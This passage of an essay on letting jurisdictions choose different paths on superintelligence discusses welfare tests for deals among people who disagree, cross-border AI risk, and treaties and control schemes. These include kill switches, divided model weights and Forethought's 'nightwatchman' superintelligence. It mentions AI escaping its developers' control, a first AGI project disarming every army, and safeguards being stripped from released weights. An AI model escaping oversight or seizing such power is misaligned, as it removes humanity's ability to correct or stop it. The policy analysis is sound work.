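Both factors are positive for a person who thinks the event likely and prefers *c*, and both are negative for a person who thinks it unlikely and prefers *d*. The product is positive in either case, so the two people choose the same plan even though they disagree about how likely the event is and whether *c* is better than *d*.

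Mongin argues that an outside observer needs more reason to endorse a plan than the fact that people prefer it. The observer has to look at their reasons, and if these contradict each other, they cannot all support the plan. The plan may still be good, but the agreement is much weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

Groups can also agree on a constitution because they expect different futures. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps that disagree about an amendment. Each is convinced that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side, so both support a two-thirds rule. Enthusiasts and abstainers could found a jurisdiction this way, leaving the question of superintelligence to a later vote that each camp is sure it will win.

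### Two stricter tests

Economists have proposed tests that try to separate real gains from bets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a condition to the Pareto test. Arrangement *f* no-betting-Pareto dominates arrangement *g* if

1. everyone the change affects strictly prefers *f* to *g*, given their own beliefs, and
2. there is a single set of probabilities *p*₀ under which all of them would have higher expected utility from *f* than from *g*.

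Writing *s* for a possible state of the world, the second condition is

Σₛ *p*₀(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > Σₛ *p*₀(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)) for every affected person *i*.

A deal passes if all the parties could share some belief *p*₀ and still want the deal, even if none of them holds that belief. The sale of the claim fails because the buyers would want it only if the chance of success were above 50 percent, and the sellers only if it were below.

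People who disagree about the odds can still make a deal that they would all want if they agreed. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and would be worth $10 million if it succeeded. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30 percent, but he offers the million for half the profit, which is worthwhile for him if the chance is above about 18 percent. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on either figure.

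Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, instead judge an arrangement under every "reasonable" belief. In the basic version, these are all the weighted averages of the parties' own beliefs, so in the example of the claim they are all the probabilities from 20 to 90 percent. Their *belief-neutral* criterion takes two forms:

- Given a way of adding up people's welfare, *x* is belief-neutral superior to *y* if expected total welfare is at least as high under *x* for every reasonable belief, and higher for at least one.
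- *y* is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some other feasible arrangement would raise somebody's expected utility and lower nobody's. The better arrangement may differ from belief to belief. If no reasonable belief allows such an improvement, *y* is belief-neutral Pareto efficient.

Their example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about a pillow's stuffing. Joe is 90 percent sure that it is natural, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is artificial. The loser pays the winner $100, and the winner spends $50 to replace the pillow, which they must cut open to settle the bet. Each expects to make $35, but together they are certain to lose $50 whichever of them is right, so the bet is worse than no bet.

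The bet is inferior because it wastes $50, not because $100 changes hands. Selling the AI claim wastes nothing, so if both sides care only about expected amounts of money, the belief-neutral criterion ranks the sale neither above nor below no sale. This changes if losses hurt more than equal gains help. Suppose each side starts with 100 and welfare is the logarithm of wealth. Whatever happens to the AI economy, one side ends up with 150 and the other with 50, so total welfare falls from 9.21 to 8.92, though each side expects to gain from the sale.

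The belief-neutral criterion can rank no sale above a sale that both sides want, whereas the no-betting test can only fail to count the sale as an improvement. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic in this respect, and limit it to cases where the planner is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted.

### Two separation deals

A society in which everyone now gets a payoff of 12 whatever happens to AI could divide in two ways (all payoffs here are invented). In the *taste-driven* deal, abstainers set up an AI-free jurisdiction because they would dislike life with AI even if it succeeded. In the *forecast-driven* deal, enthusiasts and cautious people want the same riches. The enthusiasts take the data centres and robot factories, the cautious people take the farms and ordinary industry, and the new border lowers each group's payoff by 1.

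| Arrangement | Enthusiasts, if AI succeeds | Enthusiasts, if it fails | Other group, if AI succeeds | Other group, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared society | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Taste-driven separation | 18 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Forecast-driven separation | 19 | 3 | 3 | 19 |

Suppose again that the enthusiasts put the chance of success at 90 percent and the other group puts it at 20 percent. The taste-driven deal then gives the enthusiasts an expected payoff of 17.2 and the other group 15. The forecast-driven deal gives them 17.4 and 15.8. By their own forecasts, both groups do better under the forecast-driven deal, even though it creates no value and uses some up on a border.

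The stricter tests reverse this ranking. In the taste-driven deal, enthusiasts gain if the chance of success is above 25 percent and abstainers gain at any odds, so the deal passes the no-betting test. Total welfare is 33 or 25, depending on the outcome, compared with 24 in the shared society, so the deal is also belief-neutral superior if everyone's welfare counts equally. In the forecast-driven deal, enthusiasts gain only if the chance of success is above 56 percent, and cautious people gain only if it is below 44 percent. No shared forecast satisfies both groups, and total welfare is 22 whatever happens, so the deal fails both tests.

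A still stricter test, considered in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013), would require each party to think the deal good for all the others. The taste-driven deal would fail this test too, because by the abstainers' forecast of 20 percent, the enthusiasts would get only 11.6 from separating. In the paper's example, a father tells his daughter that if she trusts her own forecast, she should have warned her partner to stay away. His complaint works against the sale of the claim, where each side hopes to profit from the other's mistake. It is less convincing against the taste-driven deal, because the abstainers get 15 whether or not the enthusiasts are mistaken.

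In real deals, people would act on both their tastes and their forecasts. *AI 2040*, for example, allows people to trade claims to space. Someone who would rather own a farm than a galaxy gains by selling whatever the forecast, but someone who sells because they expect the claim to become worthless is betting against the buyer.

The no-betting test also has weaknesses that matter for AI. One is that the shared belief *p*₀ may give weight to an event that every party considers impossible. Gilboa and colleagues describe two investors, each certain of a different future, whose joint project passes the test even though it would pay both of them well only in a third future that neither expects. Negotiators could get a bad separation deal through the test in the same way, by adding a remote possibility in which superintelligence makes both new jurisdictions extremely rich. The belief-neutral criterion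 avoids this because it uses only averages of the parties' own beliefs.

A deal can also fail as a whole even though each stage passes. In a two-step example from Gayer and colleagues, both parties would accept the first step if they put the chance of some event between 33 and 40 percent, and the second if they put it between 60 and 67 percent. No single probability justifies the two steps together. Parties that negotiate a separation treaty chapter by chapter would therefore need to test it as a whole.

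Few people have an exact probability for the success of superintelligence. Gilboa and Samuelson think the no-betting test may be too narrow for such people (*No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*). *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone accepts the same range of probabilities.

### Respecting people's own beliefs

There is a good case for letting people act on their forecasts anyway. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two adults who know they disagree from betting on it if they harm nobody else. A regulator who objected might know the odds no better than they do. An investor who thinks a market is a bubble is sometimes right, even though most other investors always disagree.

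Duffie also doubts that anyone can tell people's forecasts from their tastes by looking at their choices. A seller might put the chance of AI success at 60 percent but expect to be so comfortable in a successful AI economy that money would be worth only a sixth as much to them there. In bets on AI success, this seller would behave exactly like someone who puts the chance at 20 percent and values money equally in both futures, because both give success and failure weights of one to four (0.6 × 1/6 to 0.4, and 0.2 to 0.8). For the comfortable seller, the sale is a kind of insurance. It passes the no-betting test if money keeps its value for the buyers, because at a shared forecast of 60 percent the buyers expect to gain 10 in money and the seller gains too.

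Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, turn a related worry into a theorem. They propose three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- It allows any deal among people who share the same beliefs.
- If it allows several unrelated deals of that kind, it also allows them as a package.
- If it allows a package of two unrelated deals, it allows each of them alone.

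Only a regulator that permits every voluntary deal can meet all three. Suppose Ann and Bill want to bet against each other. Ann could instead take her side of the bet by insuring Cai, who shares her forecast, and Bill could take his by insuring Djal, who shares his. Each insurance deal is acceptable, and so is the package. But the same payments could be made through a bet between Ann and Bill and an insurance deal between Cai and Djal. If the regulator must allow each part of an acceptable package on its own, it must allow the bet.

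The third condition seems too strong, because removing Cai and Djal removes the people whose need for insurance justified the payments. But the no-betting test also violates the second condition, which is harder to give up. The test would approve two harmless deals in separate places but reject them if someone submitted them together, because Ann's and Bill's forecasts point in opposite directions.

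The main reply to Duffie is that people can respect a choice without treating it as evidence of a gain. Mongin likewise separates whether citizens' unanimous decisions are legitimate from whether their unanimous preferences show what is better. Cautious people may have every right to sell the claim, but the sale doesn't show that both sides will benefit. The stricter tests also don't require a neutral judge of the odds. People can use the no-betting test to check whether any shared forecast would justify a deal without deciding which forecast is correct.

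A common authority that has to rank arrangements consistently, using one set of probabilities and one set of values, also runs into difficulty if it always follows unanimous preferences. Mongin explains that if people's beliefs and values differ, the authority would have to copy either one person's beliefs or one person's values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar conflict even for an authority that treats people's beliefs more flexibly.

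Duffie's argument from consent is also weaker when one person bets on behalf of another. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending an individual's right to gamble on an unusual forecast, but not a pension fund's right to do so with its members' savings. Leaders who negotiate a separation are more like the fund, because they would be betting with the prospects of citizens who may not share their forecast and children too young to have one.

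### Judging a deal before and after the facts are known

Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made before the outcome is known and *ex post* if it is made after. The sale of the claim looks good to both sides ex ante. Ex post, one side is 50 richer and the other 50 poorer, as anyone could have predicted when they signed. Gayer and colleagues point out that people's welfare still matters once the outcome is known, but the probabilities they assigned beforehand no longer do.

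Some economists therefore apply the Pareto test only to final outcomes. A planner works out how good each outcome would be for people, then weighs the outcomes by the planner's own probabilities. Mongin objects that these economists don't say where those probabilities should come from. Critics add that no outcome is truly final. For example, an AI economy might thrive for ten years and then collapse.

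Good insurance can also look bad in hindsight. In Crès and Tvede's example, there are two possible futures. In one, Cai has 2 and Djal has 0.1, and in the other the amounts are reversed. They agree that whoever has 2 will give the other 1. One of them will end up poorer for having signed, but the deal removes the risk of living on 0.1 for both, and both would have signed even if they had swapped forecasts.

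A clause for reopening the deal can combine the two points of view. Suppose the groups in the separation example agree to meet again once they know how the AI economy has done, and to divide the total payoff equally. Assume they can transfer payoffs between them like money.

| Deal with equal sharing afterwards | Each group, if AI succeeds | Each group, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-driven separation | 16.5 | 12.5 |
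| Forecast-driven separation | 11 | 11 |

With the results shared, the taste-driven deal gives both groups more than 12 whatever happens, so they can sign it without agreeing on the odds. The forecast-driven deal gives both less than 12 whatever happens, so neither would sign. Proposing to share the results is therefore a useful test in negotiations. If both sides then lose interest in separating, they probably wanted the separation as a bet.

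Weaker sharing clauses shrink the bet without removing it. If the groups moved only halfway to equal shares, the winner of the forecast-driven deal would get 15 and the loser would get 7 instead of 3. Both groups would still sign, because the enthusiasts would expect 14.2 and the cautious people 13.4. Enthusiasts who must give away part of their success also have less reason to work for it, which the table doesn't include.

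The clause would also need a date, a definition of success, and somebody to apply them. Applying them would be easier than judging the odds in advance, since an arbitrator can look at incomes, prices and accidents that have already happened. But if superintelligence kills everyone, as the worried engineer fears, nobody will be left to reopen the deal. A clause meant for that danger would have to take effect on early warnings, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, and the two engineers would probably still disagree about what the warning meant.

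## Dangers that cross borders and the authority needed to contain them

Separate jurisdictions work best when each bears the results of its own choices, as Tiebout's fifth assumption requires. AI can break that assumption because products and information leak across borders and stronger neighbours put pressure on people who abstain. A catastrophe, such as superintelligence killing everyone, may also reach people who never signed a separation deal or stood to gain from one.

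### Leaks, pressure and catastrophe

*Leaks* happen because software and ideas are easy to copy. A mild example is a chatbot that reaches children in a state that forbids it. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, is more serious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly, and that the model's safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Information alone can sometimes spread a danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall that probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it.

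An AI-free jurisdiction can tolerate many AI products getting across its border. It can block websites and confiscate devices, and most of its residents don't want the products anyway. But it cannot stop a criminal abroad from using leaked model weights to attack its hospitals.

*Pressure* comes from neighbours that grow richer and better armed. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of the United States growing by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent. If their economies start out equal, America's is nine times bigger after ten years, and America could easily crush China. Slower growth can produce a similar gap over a longer period. If two equal economies grow at 10 percent and 2 percent a year, the first is more than nine times bigger after thirty years. The smaller country may then be unable to defend itself. A common authority could respond with a shared army like UniGov's, and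 stronger countries would have to keep their promises to weaker ones for a very long time. But nobody would have to control which AI systems the stronger countries build.

People cannot avoid a catastrophe by living differently. An engineered pandemic, or a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control, would reach an AI-free jurisdiction as easily as anywhere else. Somebody has to prevent such a disaster where it would start, which may be inside a jurisdiction that wants to take the risk.

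*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that rules should reach as far as the harm they are meant to control. By that standard, a town can decide about a noisy data centre, but a worldwide danger needs rules that bind everyone. The standard is also a reason not to impose such rules on matters that don't affect everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists drawbacks of international coordination: it limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for experiments and can require long negotiations between countries with different values.

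### Small risks that add up

Suppose 20 jurisdictions develop advanced AI, and each independently has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a global disaster. The chance that all of them avoid one for a year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

| Jurisdictions that develop advanced AI | Chance of a global disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
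|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| 19 | 17.4% | 85.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |

If one of the 20 jurisdictions gives up AI completely, its residents change their whole way of life but lower their yearly risk only from 18.2 to 17.4 percent. To keep the total risk over a century below 10 percent, each jurisdiction would have to hold its own yearly risk to about 1 in 19,000.

The 1 percent figure is invented, and the risks might not be independent. If every jurisdiction used the same safety methods, and those methods either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, the total risk would be much closer to 1 percent a year. The risk could also fall as developers learn, or rise as their systems become more capable. But as long as the risks are partly independent, each additional developer adds to the total. So the many experiments that Nozick hoped people would learn from would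 make a disaster more likely.

### The most optimistic jurisdiction decides

None of these developers has to be selfish or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that all want what is best for the world and could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several parties can act for all, the party with the most optimistic estimate decides.

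In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each of *N* parties estimates that value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the chance that at least one party goes ahead with a harmful project is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single party then makes the mistake 16 percent of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent.

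Dividing the world into more jurisdictions can therefore make the unilateralist's curse worse. Obeying local law does not help, because the nation with the most favorable view of a project is the one most likely to allow it.

The parties can do better by sharing evidence, or by treating the others' restraint as a sign that their own estimate is too high. In one version of the model, a party that knows three others face the same choice should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* (2023) argues that parties who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the curse. Voting also works well. If five parties face the project above, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 58 percent when each acts alone, but the chance that a majority wrongly approves it is 3 percent.

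If only parties able to carry out a project can vote on it, the vote leaves out those who thought it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. Bostrom and colleagues note that this could skew the result. In a vote on superintelligence, such a rule would exclude every AI-free jurisdiction.

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because they let the most pessimistic party decide. A common authority that needed unanimous consent to forbid superintelligence would probably never forbid it, and the same applies to permitting it.

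*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without everyone's approval usually do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures. The case for acting without everyone's approval is also weaker when nobody can undo the result. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

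### Common limits on development, local choice about use

A fairly modest common authority would control only the development of dangerous AI. Each jurisdiction could then decide how to use the systems that remained legal. One might let AI run its hospitals while another kept it out of its schools, but neither could train a superintelligence.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty that would do this for as long as superintelligence remains too dangerous to build. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and these are its main rules:

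- Nobody may train an AI with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. There are exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.
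- Members respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary they disrupt the offending project.

Under the treaty, people could go on using existing AI. It would have to cover the whole world because if only the most cautious countries halted AI development, others would catch up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company drew level, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years.

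The ban on research is controversial, but its proponents want it because better algorithms would let training runs escape inspection. By their figures, such algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would no longer monitor it.

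The division between development and use also lasts only while existing models are fairly harmless. If a trained model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, then according to Scher and colleagues, governments would also have to control how people use it. That would remove some of the choices the treaty leaves to each jurisdiction. The boundary is already becoming less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that AI companies now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

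Plan A, the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040*, is less strict. The two countries inspect each other's data centres and set a common ceiling on how capable AI may be, which they raise at the same rate. Everyone in the world may use the resulting systems. *AI 2040* relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" instead of a single enforcer. This is a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power.

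### A guard on every spacecraft

A treaty among countries works because inspectors can reach a suspicious building within days. If people settled other galaxies, inspectors could not travel between them that quickly. The research group Forethought cites an estimate that empires have historically held together with message delays of up to about three months. News of an attack on a distant galaxy might take millions of years to arrive, and the neighbours might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than send help.

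Some disasters would also leave nobody able to punish those responsible. Forethought's most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered, but Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that it can at about 25 percent. Forethought also worries about colonies that create suffering on an enormous scale or waste resources in a race to claim more territory.

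Its answer is to send the police along with the settlers. The nightwatchman superintelligence on each probe would enforce a short universal code. Its name comes from Nozick's term for a minimal state, and it would work like this:

1. Before any probes leave, people agree on the code and on the nightwatchman's design. Later would be too late, because a hostile colony might outrun or overpower a guard that arrived after it.
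2. The nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It may have to monitor heavy industry, inspect how the settlers use their computers, and make sure that any new superintelligence cannot interfere with it.
3. It stops settlers from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise they govern themselves.
4. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself.
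5. It accepts changes to the code from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote.

Settlers could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, because they would otherwise wait millions of years to find out whether the other side had cheated.

The nightwatchman would have to be extremely reliable, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. If each of the 80 billion galaxies in KH's estimate had one guard, and each guard had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, the expected number of failures would be 0.08. It would rise to 80,000 if each galaxy had a million inhabited star systems, each with its own guard.

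If every colony's guard had the same design, one flaw could disable them all. Using different designs avoids this but creates more chances for a mistake. If each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, a single design leaves a 1 percent chance that no colony has a working guard. With twenty designs, that chance is practically zero, but there is an 18 percent chance that at least one design is flawed and leaves the colonies using it unprotected. Twenty designs are better if a failure harms only the colony where it happens, but one design is better if a single unguarded colony could destroy everything.

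Forethought also warns that a bad code might last forever. A long code could stop moral progress, and a short one might leave loopholes. It adds that the surveillance would probably be extensive and that some people would find it incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, although this would leave nothing to prevent suffering within each galaxy. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather start by increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system, to see what goes wrong before anybody leaves.

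| Arrangement | What it forbids everywhere | What each jurisdiction decides | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit on development | AI above a fixed level | Whether and how to use weaker AI | Inspectors of chips and research | Forever |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | How to use existing AI | A coalition led by the United States and China | Until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
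| Plan A | AI above a ceiling that rises over time | How to use AI below the ceiling | The United States and China, which audit each other | Until people are very sure that AI is safe, perhaps around 2040 |
| Nightwatchman | Seizing property, endangering the universe, causing vast suffering | Nearly everything else | A superintelligence in every colony | Possibly until the galaxies lose contact |

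The nightwatchman has to be so powerful because it leaves people by far the most freedom to build. Human inspectors can police a world without superintelligence because they mostly have to find chips. If superintelligence were permitted, they would have to judge and restrain minds far more capable than their own.

### An authority that nobody can leave

Free exit cannot protect people from a bad common authority, just as it cannot protect them from Tegmark's benevolent dictator. If a group could leave the authority's reach, it could build whatever the authority forbids and put everyone else in danger again. Nobody can therefore be free to leave an authority that protects every jurisdiction. People could only object from within, which Hirschman calls "voice", and a superintelligent enforcer might be able to ignore them.

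This problem is especially awkward for an AI-free jurisdiction. Once its neighbours have superintelligence, it probably needs an equally capable AI to keep theirs out, whether that AI belongs to the jurisdiction, like KH's enforcing AI, or to the common authority. Residents who moved there because work and friendship mean more without machines may accept an AI they never see, but those who moved because they think nobody can make superintelligence safe would have to trust their lives to one.

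How much power people should give the authority depends on how large the danger is. If each of the 20 jurisdictions runs a 1 percent yearly risk, the chance of disaster over ten years is 87 percent. Most people would then accept an authority that removed the danger, even if it had a 5 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. With a yearly risk of 0.01 percent in each jurisdiction, the chance over ten years is only 2 percent, and the same authority seems worth creating only if tyranny would be much less terrible than the disaster. So the two engineers who disagreed about superintelligence will also disagree about how strong a world police force to create.

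A world government might also arise without people ever deciding to create one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first project to build AGI advances to superintelligence so quickly that nobody can check its power. The project might then be able to disarm every army and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, which would in effect make it a world government that no other country had agreed to.

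### Narrow powers, shared control and delay

A narrow mandate is the nightwatchman's main safeguard. Forethought would not trust any present government with so much surveillance, because tools for catching terrorists can also be used to catch dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably enforce a short list of rules and nothing else. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees of this kind. That seems right, because the limit on the mandate is only as strong as the guarantee. A machine powerful enough to stop vacuum decay could also suppress a religion, and the settlers would be unable to resist.

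*Shared control* relies less on the machine. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres with kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

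This makes it harder for one country to seize control, but does much less to protect against the founders acting together. An AI-free country outside the group could still do fairly well. Any country that agrees not to train the most advanced models would get a share of the project's equity and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refuse would be shut out of AI-related trade. AI-free countries would lose nothing by agreeing, since they never wanted to train such models, but they would have little say in how the project runs.

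Sharing control also requires the strongest countries to agree on how to divide it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that America and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who sets the limits. Plan A gives Chinese companies time and information to catch up. Friedman expects this to make the deal attractive to China and unacceptable to America, and expects the reverse for a deal that preserved a decisive American lead.

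An authority could also be temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, and the draft treaty for the joint project requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. An expiry date helps only if somebody can enforce it. The kill switches and divided weights might make that possible for a while, but probably not after a superintelligence has spread beyond the project's data centres.

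*Delay* avoids having to trust a superintelligent guard until people know how to make one safe. In the meantime, human inspectors can do the enforcing. The difficulty is that delays may not last. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two:

- Treaties break down. The New START nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.
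- Even with good inspections, a country might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with them.
- Chips and algorithms improve until a dangerous AI no longer needs a giant data centre.
- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while people wait for AI that might help with them.

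Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty becomes harder to enforce as technology improves, but they think that making superintelligence safe could take decades. They doubt that early AGIs could do the research much faster, because those AIs might not be capable or trustworthy enough. Much of the disagreement between the two plans is therefore about whether the safety problems will be solved before the treaty can no longer be enforced.

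### The case for a ban first

People who want a global ban before anything else can accept separate jurisdictions, but they object to creating ones with superintelligence before anyone knows how to protect the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers cannot learn this by trial and error. Methods that work on AIs too weak to take over may fail on the first one that is strong enough, and humanity would have only one attempt. A mistaken launch could end every society, including those that wanted no part in it, which is far worse than the years of progress lost to a mistaken halt.

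This argument applies even if disaster is unlikely. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction far greater than any risk governments tolerate from nuclear power. They would lift the halt only under demanding conditions, which might include years of success in solving safety problems, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

The idea had some political support by late 2026. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act before another warning shot. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published the same month, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for slower, coordinated development, but wanted practical measures to follow. In November, the head of the UN urged countries to set up AI safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish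 AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). These calls fall well short of a treaty with inspectors.

Critics can say a ban settles the disagreement by giving one side what it wants. Enthusiasts would lose the technology they care about most, and some people would die of diseases it might have cured. Others think the danger is too remote to justify the expense. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the loudest objection to Plan A and in some ways the best. Supporters of a ban can answer that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so proof may come too late.

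A badly designed ban could also make things worse. In the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader argued that if factories kept making more and better chips during a long shutdown that then collapsed, AI would advance much faster than it would have before the shutdown. The reader proposed reducing the number of chips and banning research into more efficient ones, so that anyone who broke the agreement would need a long time to catch up.

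Bans also differ in whether people could ever choose superintelligence. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, enthusiasts might eventually get a jurisdiction with it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If a permanent ban were worldwide, enthusiasts could choose only among ways of living without superintelligence.

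## What makes a right to leave real

Separate jurisdictions help only the people who can get into one that suits them. A thirty-year-old woman in an AI-free jurisdiction may have every legal right to move and still be stuck there. Free exit has at least five conditions:

- *Permission to go.* Nobody stops her by force or punishes her relatives for her departure.
- *Admission elsewhere.* Some other jurisdiction lets her in and lets her stay.
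- *Money.* She can pay the fare and support herself until she finds work.
- *Knowledge of alternatives.* She knows that other jurisdictions exist and roughly what life in them is like.
- *A mind that nobody has shaped to refuse them.* If her upbringing has made leaving unthinkable, an open border and a free ticket won't help her.

A common authority can supply some of these conditions much more easily than others. Alexander's UniGov would provide a ticket, a place to go and lessons about the alternatives. But no official can easily find out whether a woman who says she is happy at home would still say so if she had grown up differently.

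### Whether permission is enough

Kukathas thinks permission to leave is most of what makes the right real. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) quotes him as calling the right to leave inalienable and the individual's "only fundamental right". On this view, neither people's preferences nor how they came to have them affects whether they are free. A woman who wants to stay and does stay is free, even if her community taught her to want it. In a 1992 essay, *Are There Any Cultural Rights?*, Kukathas did add that people need a wider society that is open to those who leave, so he accepts something like the condition of admission too.

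Kukathas defends this low standard by pointing out that much of what people do, including what they cherish most, comes from whim and accident. If only a carefully considered decision to stay counted as free, hardly anyone would qualify. Someone would also have to judge which decisions were careful enough, and minority communities have suffered a good deal from outsiders who were sure they knew what was best for them.

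A post on the economics site Econlib (2010) applies this view to the Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology. Amish women are poor by American standards, live in a very patriarchal culture and face intense pressure to stay. But they may legally leave, and nobody threatens them with violence if they try. The post concludes that their situation is objectionable but that they are just as free as other American women.

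The best-known reply is *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), in which the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argues that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young with little say, and grow up believing that they exist to serve a family. By the time a woman has good reason to go, she may have four children and no income. This also weakens her position at home, because she cannot credibly threaten to leave.

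Fagan describes three ways in which a culture can hold someone back. It can forbid what she wants to do. It can leave the choice open but punish her for making it, for example by banishing her. Or it can shape her so thoroughly that leaving would mean becoming a different person. Fagan's main example is Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindustani communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law gave these women the same right to divorce as anyone else. But they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally, their religion forbade divorce and remarriage, and a daughter who came home would disgrace her parents.

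Fagan admits that many people leave such communities and do well. One woman he quotes clearly describes the "false" honour she had to uphold, so her upbringing had not stopped her from seeing through it. Fagan claims only that people differ greatly in how able they are to leave, and that an equal legal right hides this difference.

Kukathas and Okin are partly answering different questions. Kukathas mainly asks when outsiders may interfere with a community, and the absence of force is a fairly good reason for them to keep out. Okin asks whether a community treats its members well, which, as Bader pointed out, nobody can tell from the fact that they stay. Someone can agree with both, but Okin's question matters more for jurisdictional pluralism, because the case for it rests on the claim that people end up under rules they prefer.

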